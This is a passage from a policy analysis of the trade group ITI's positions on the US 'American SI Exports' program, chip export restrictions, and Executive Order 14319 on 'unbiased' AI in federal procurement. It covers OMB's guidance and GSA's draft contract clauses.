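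That request would do more for most exporters than the program itself, because a larger licensing staff could shorten the wait for everyone. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page lists prioritized license processing as one of the main benefits for selected consortia. Under the formal call, however, officials decide case by case whether to provide it and promise no particular result. Priority also moves only some applicants up the queue, and it becomes less valuable as more of them receive it.

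Flynn wanted the United States and its allies to adopt matching controls on chipmaking equipment, because allied companies could otherwise sell China what American companies could not. He opposed the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track exported AI chips. He argued that a government tracking mandate would feed foreign fears that Washington controls American technology. He also asked Congress to leave technical limits to BIS rather than lock them into statute for years.

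### The first packages

Commerce received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days. On that schedule, a complete application filed on the last day would have received a decision by about 19 September. Commerce announced its first selections on 16 November, about two months later.

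Commerce chose 33 packages (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then it had renamed the program "American SI Exports", because the administration now called AI "Super Intelligence". The 33 were a first group, so the other 45 applicants had not necessarily been rejected.

The Salesforce package, an example of what a foreign customer might buy, combines the company's cloud infrastructure, data governance from Informatica, AI models from Salesforce and other developers, and a platform for running AI agents. American diplomats can now offer it to foreign governments and companies from a "menu" of approved packages.

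Commerce was due to open a second route on 30 November for companies seeking support for a single foreign deal. These companies would not need to offer the full stack. The change partly addressed the complaints about consortia, though nothing on record connects it to a particular comment.

Three days after the first selections, Commerce published new restrictions on chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits sales to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts U.S.-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. A selected consortium therefore needs a license for the chips it supplies to a Malaysian-owned data center,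 and the only benefit of its selection may be a faster review of the application.

The new rule took effect on publication, and companies then had 60 days to comment. In June, Flynn had asked for "meaningful engagement" with industry in developing such measures. The rule also formally rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a set of chip export regulations that the government had never enforced.

The main objection to the exports program is that it may subsidize sales that would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft, not simply approve deals that industry would pursue without it. ITIF's evidence that large companies were already building abroad supports this objection, although ITIF cited it to argue against government gatekeeping.

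Flynn argued that the program would reduce the use of Chinese AI by increasing American exports. That is true only where the program changes a buyer's decision. Commerce seems to have recognized this, since its call favored markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But it did not require this, and it set no limit on the number of packages it would approve. The program could fairly be judged by whether selected consortia win contracts that would otherwise have gone to a Chinese supplier, but by early December 2026 they had been on the program's menu for less than three weeks.

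In June, before Commerce had selected any packages, ITI's Flynn asked Congress to write the program into law through the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act. A statute would prevent a later president from revoking the program by executive order, as Trump did with Biden's data center order six months after it was issued.

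## The order on "unbiased" AI in government

A search found no ITI statement on Executive Order 14319 from the time Trump signed it. A year later, ITI asked the government to drop the contract requirement that resulted from the order.

### The two principles

Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

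- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

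The exception at the end of the second principle lets companies comply by disclosing the ideological judgments built into their models. Trump told OMB, the White House budget office, to let vendors do this by publishing the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), specifications, test results or similar documents. Agencies were to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

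Disclosure helps less with truth-seeking, since publishing a system prompt doesn't make a false answer true. Trump told OMB to "account for technical limitations" and to avoid over-prescription. This allows for the errors that every language model makes, but the order gives no figure for how many are acceptable.

New contracts must require compliance with both principles. If a vendor breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for taking the system out of service. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where feasible.

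### What a chatbot company would have to show

OMB had until 20 November 2025 to turn the order into guidance. It held listening sessions with industry, where it wanted to learn whether companies instructed their models on political topics, according to Washington Technology's *White House seeks industry input as it crafts "anti-woke" AI guidelines* (2025). OMB issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December. The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

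Suppose a company wants to sell a benefits agency a chatbot that answers questions from the public. The agency must ask for four things:

1. an acceptable use policy
2. a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
3. tutorials or guides for users
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which an ordinary email inbox may be enough

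A large developer probably has the first three already. But because the public would use this chatbot, the agency might decide it needs more. It could ask for the system prompt, the types of output the company filters, and any training done abroad. It could also ask what the company changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would seem to include those of American states.

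The agency could also ask for bias tests. One common type uses pairs of politically opposed prompts. For example, the company might ask its chatbot for the best case for raising a benefit, then the best case for cutting it, and check whether one answer was more grudging. If the company had built its chatbot on another developer's model, it might also have to disclose any filters, instructions or fine-tuning it had added.

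If the chatbot wrongly tells an applicant that a program has closed, the company should not lose its contract over that one answer, because Vought reserved termination for a vendor that "refuses to take corrective action". But he also told agencies to label the requirements as material to payment. If the company had knowingly misdescribed its model, that label could help the government sue it under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

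### ITI's silence in 2025

Oxman's July 2025 statement in the White House collection of endorsements does not mention this order. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025), which is largely about the order, quotes the statement only on other subjects. This omission is not evidence that ITI approved of the order or objected to it.

Several leading providers, among the companies most affected by the order, had also not commented on it, according to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report published by The Star. The report gave Google's and Microsoft's products as examples.

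A search found no ITI submission to OMB on the guidance and no ITI reaction to it. ITI or its members may have spoken at the listening sessions, but there is no record of it.

### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, then had to write contract language to carry out the order. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles, a fairly lenient standard. But the draft was harsher than the order in two ways. It left out the exception for judgments that the user can see, and it gave contractors no period to fix a breach.

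GSA also reserved the right to test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and to keep those benchmarks secret. Other clauses went well beyond bias, giving GSA a license to use each system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibiting systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. The draft came shortly after Trump had barred agencies from using Anthropic's models because the company would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

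Other trade associations objected in writing to GSA's draft AI contract policy. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector*, the Alliance for Digital Innovation complained that GSA had not defined "ideological dogmas" and proposed a "reasonable efforts" standard. The Software & Information Industry Association wanted GSA to test models before purchase and share the results. The Business Software Alliance warned of liability under the False Claims Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA's draft AI procurement* (2026). A search found no ITI comments on the draft.

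GSA published a revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compared the two versions, and NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban* identified another change, to the contractor's basic duty.

| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Ensure that the model follows them |
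| Named example of a dogma | Diversity, equity and inclusion | None |
| Before termination | No notice or time to fix the breach | Written notice and a chance to fix it |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped |
| Government tests | Secret benchmarks | Secret benchmarks, but the government must explain the basis for its finding |
| Trade secrets | No express exemption | Contractor need not disclose them |

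Contractors gained real protections, although Trump's order had already required one of them, the chance to fix a breach. But they lost the "commercial efforts" standard, which may matter more, because a company can prove effort more easily than it can prove that its model is neutral.

ITI's earliest recorded comments on the clause came at a GSA listening session on 14 July 2026, where Megan Petersen, a senior vice president at ITI, said the definition of data had improved but was "still overly broad". Washington Technology's *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) reported that she asked GSA to exclude metadata and logs from the data that a model produces under a contract. The government would own that data, and contractors could not use it to train models or inform business decisions. A cloud company could therefore be barred from using its own usage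 logs to plan an upgrade.

Petersen told NOTUS that ITI wanted GSA to drop the "unbiased AI" requirement altogether. Without clear definitions and transparent benchmarks, she said, contractors would face "an impossible performance standard". She added that the uncertainty would grow as contractors passed the requirement down the supply chain, and that some commercial companies might stop selling to the government.

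Her reasons support clearer terms at least as well as they support removal. Other participants in the listening session suggested tying the principles to published standards, such as NIST's, and requiring only commercially reasonable efforts, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. A search found no written comments from ITI, so it is unclear whether ITI would have accepted that compromise.

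On 3 August, the last day for comments, four groups from outside the industry jointly asked GSA to remove the same requirement that ITI opposed: the privacy group EPIC (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn.

GSA made its June changes before ITI's recorded comments, so there is no basis for crediting them to ITI. Jeff Koses, a senior GSA procurement official, acknowledged at the July session that the agency needed to work on data rights, "including metadata". He made no such concession on neutrality and joked that GSA had "totally nailed the unbiased AI principles". A search found no final clause as of early December 2026 and no sign that GSA had granted either of ITI's requests.

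### ITI and the 2020 order on diversity training

ITI had been much quicker to criticize an earlier Trump order that bound contractors. In September 2020, Trump ordered agencies to add contract clauses barring certain ideas from contractors' workplace training, including the claims that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist and that people are inherently racist because of their race.

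Oxman called the order an "unprecedented overreach" and "an affront to our industry's core values" in a blog post quoted in Next TV's *Tech Companies Call Trump EO Affront to Core Values*. ITI and ten other associations then asked OMB and the Labor Department to have it rescinded. According to NCTA, their letter called the order an unwarranted intrusion into companies' efforts to combat systemic racism and defended training that tells employees they may be unconsciously biased.

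The 2025 order targets the same kind of ideas as the 2020 order, with Trump listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts he did not want incorporated into AI models. But the 2020 order controlled what companies taught their own staff, while the 2025 order sets conditions for a product the government is buying. A customer has a much stronger claim to specify the product than to supervise its supplier's staff training.

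The 2020 order was also more specific because it listed the forbidden ideas. A contractor could compare its training slides with that list, but under the 2025 order it has no similar way to check millions of chatbot answers for "ideological dogmas". ITI changed its arguments accordingly. In 2020 it defended diversity training on principle. In her published remarks in 2026, Petersen discussed definitions, benchmarks and the risk to contractors but did not criticize the 2025 order's aims.

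### The dispute over neutrality

Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but, as a customer, had an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. His main example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in September 2025 that the rule applied to any ideology.

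That is a reasonable aim for a buyer, particularly where a developer has deliberately distorted facts. The strongest objection is about who decides what counts as distortion. Stanford researchers quoted by Washington Technology called true political neutrality "theoretically and practically impossible", because people disagree about what is neutral. Krishnan's assurance is also hard to reconcile with the order, which names only one ideology. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who designed the order with him, said that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*.

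The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that liked most of the AI Action Plan, objected that the key terms had no formal definitions. It argued that officials in this and later administrations could interpret them as they wished, and developers would bear the cost of adjusting. The phrase the institute quoted, "free from top-down ideological bias", comes from the plan rather than the order, but the order's "ideological dogmas" is just as open to interpretation.

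R Street itself made much of the best counterargument, noting that the order gives vendors latitude and does not regulate models directly. It also thought new state laws on algorithmic discrimination were the more serious problem. OMB's guidance strengthened that counterargument because it relied mostly on documents, while GSA's clause weakened it by combining an undefined standard with secret tests. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, told NOTUS that he didn't believe contractors were really confused about the terms, but even he said there should be "some more discovery" on how to enforce neutrality.

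Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) went further, arguing that the order violates the First Amendment and amounts to "coerced ideological compliance". The main reply is that the government may choose what it buys. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which criticized the policy, accepted that agencies have more leeway over services for their own use, according to FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models in new Trump plan*. The constitutional problem becomes more serious if officials use contracts to control what a company says elsewhere. The order does not do that on its face, but a developer may find a separate government model too expensive to maintain and change its public model as well.

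Brookings also asked whether developers who try to reduce discrimination in hiring or lending would lose federal work. The order's text suggests they would not, because it condemns "discrimination on the basis of race or sex". Brookings argued more convincingly that compliance would be hardest for small developers. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, whose members include Google and Amazon Web Services, made a similar point about GSA's first draft.

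Its best example of the vagueness problem came from Missouri, where the attorney general had accused Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta of bias because their chatbots ranked Trump last when asked to rate five presidents on antisemitism. He said the answers disregarded "objective historical facts", although any such ranking depends on judgment. A federal contractor could train its chatbot to decline the question or explain the disagreement, but under GSA's June draft the contractor would not know in advance which response would pass the test.
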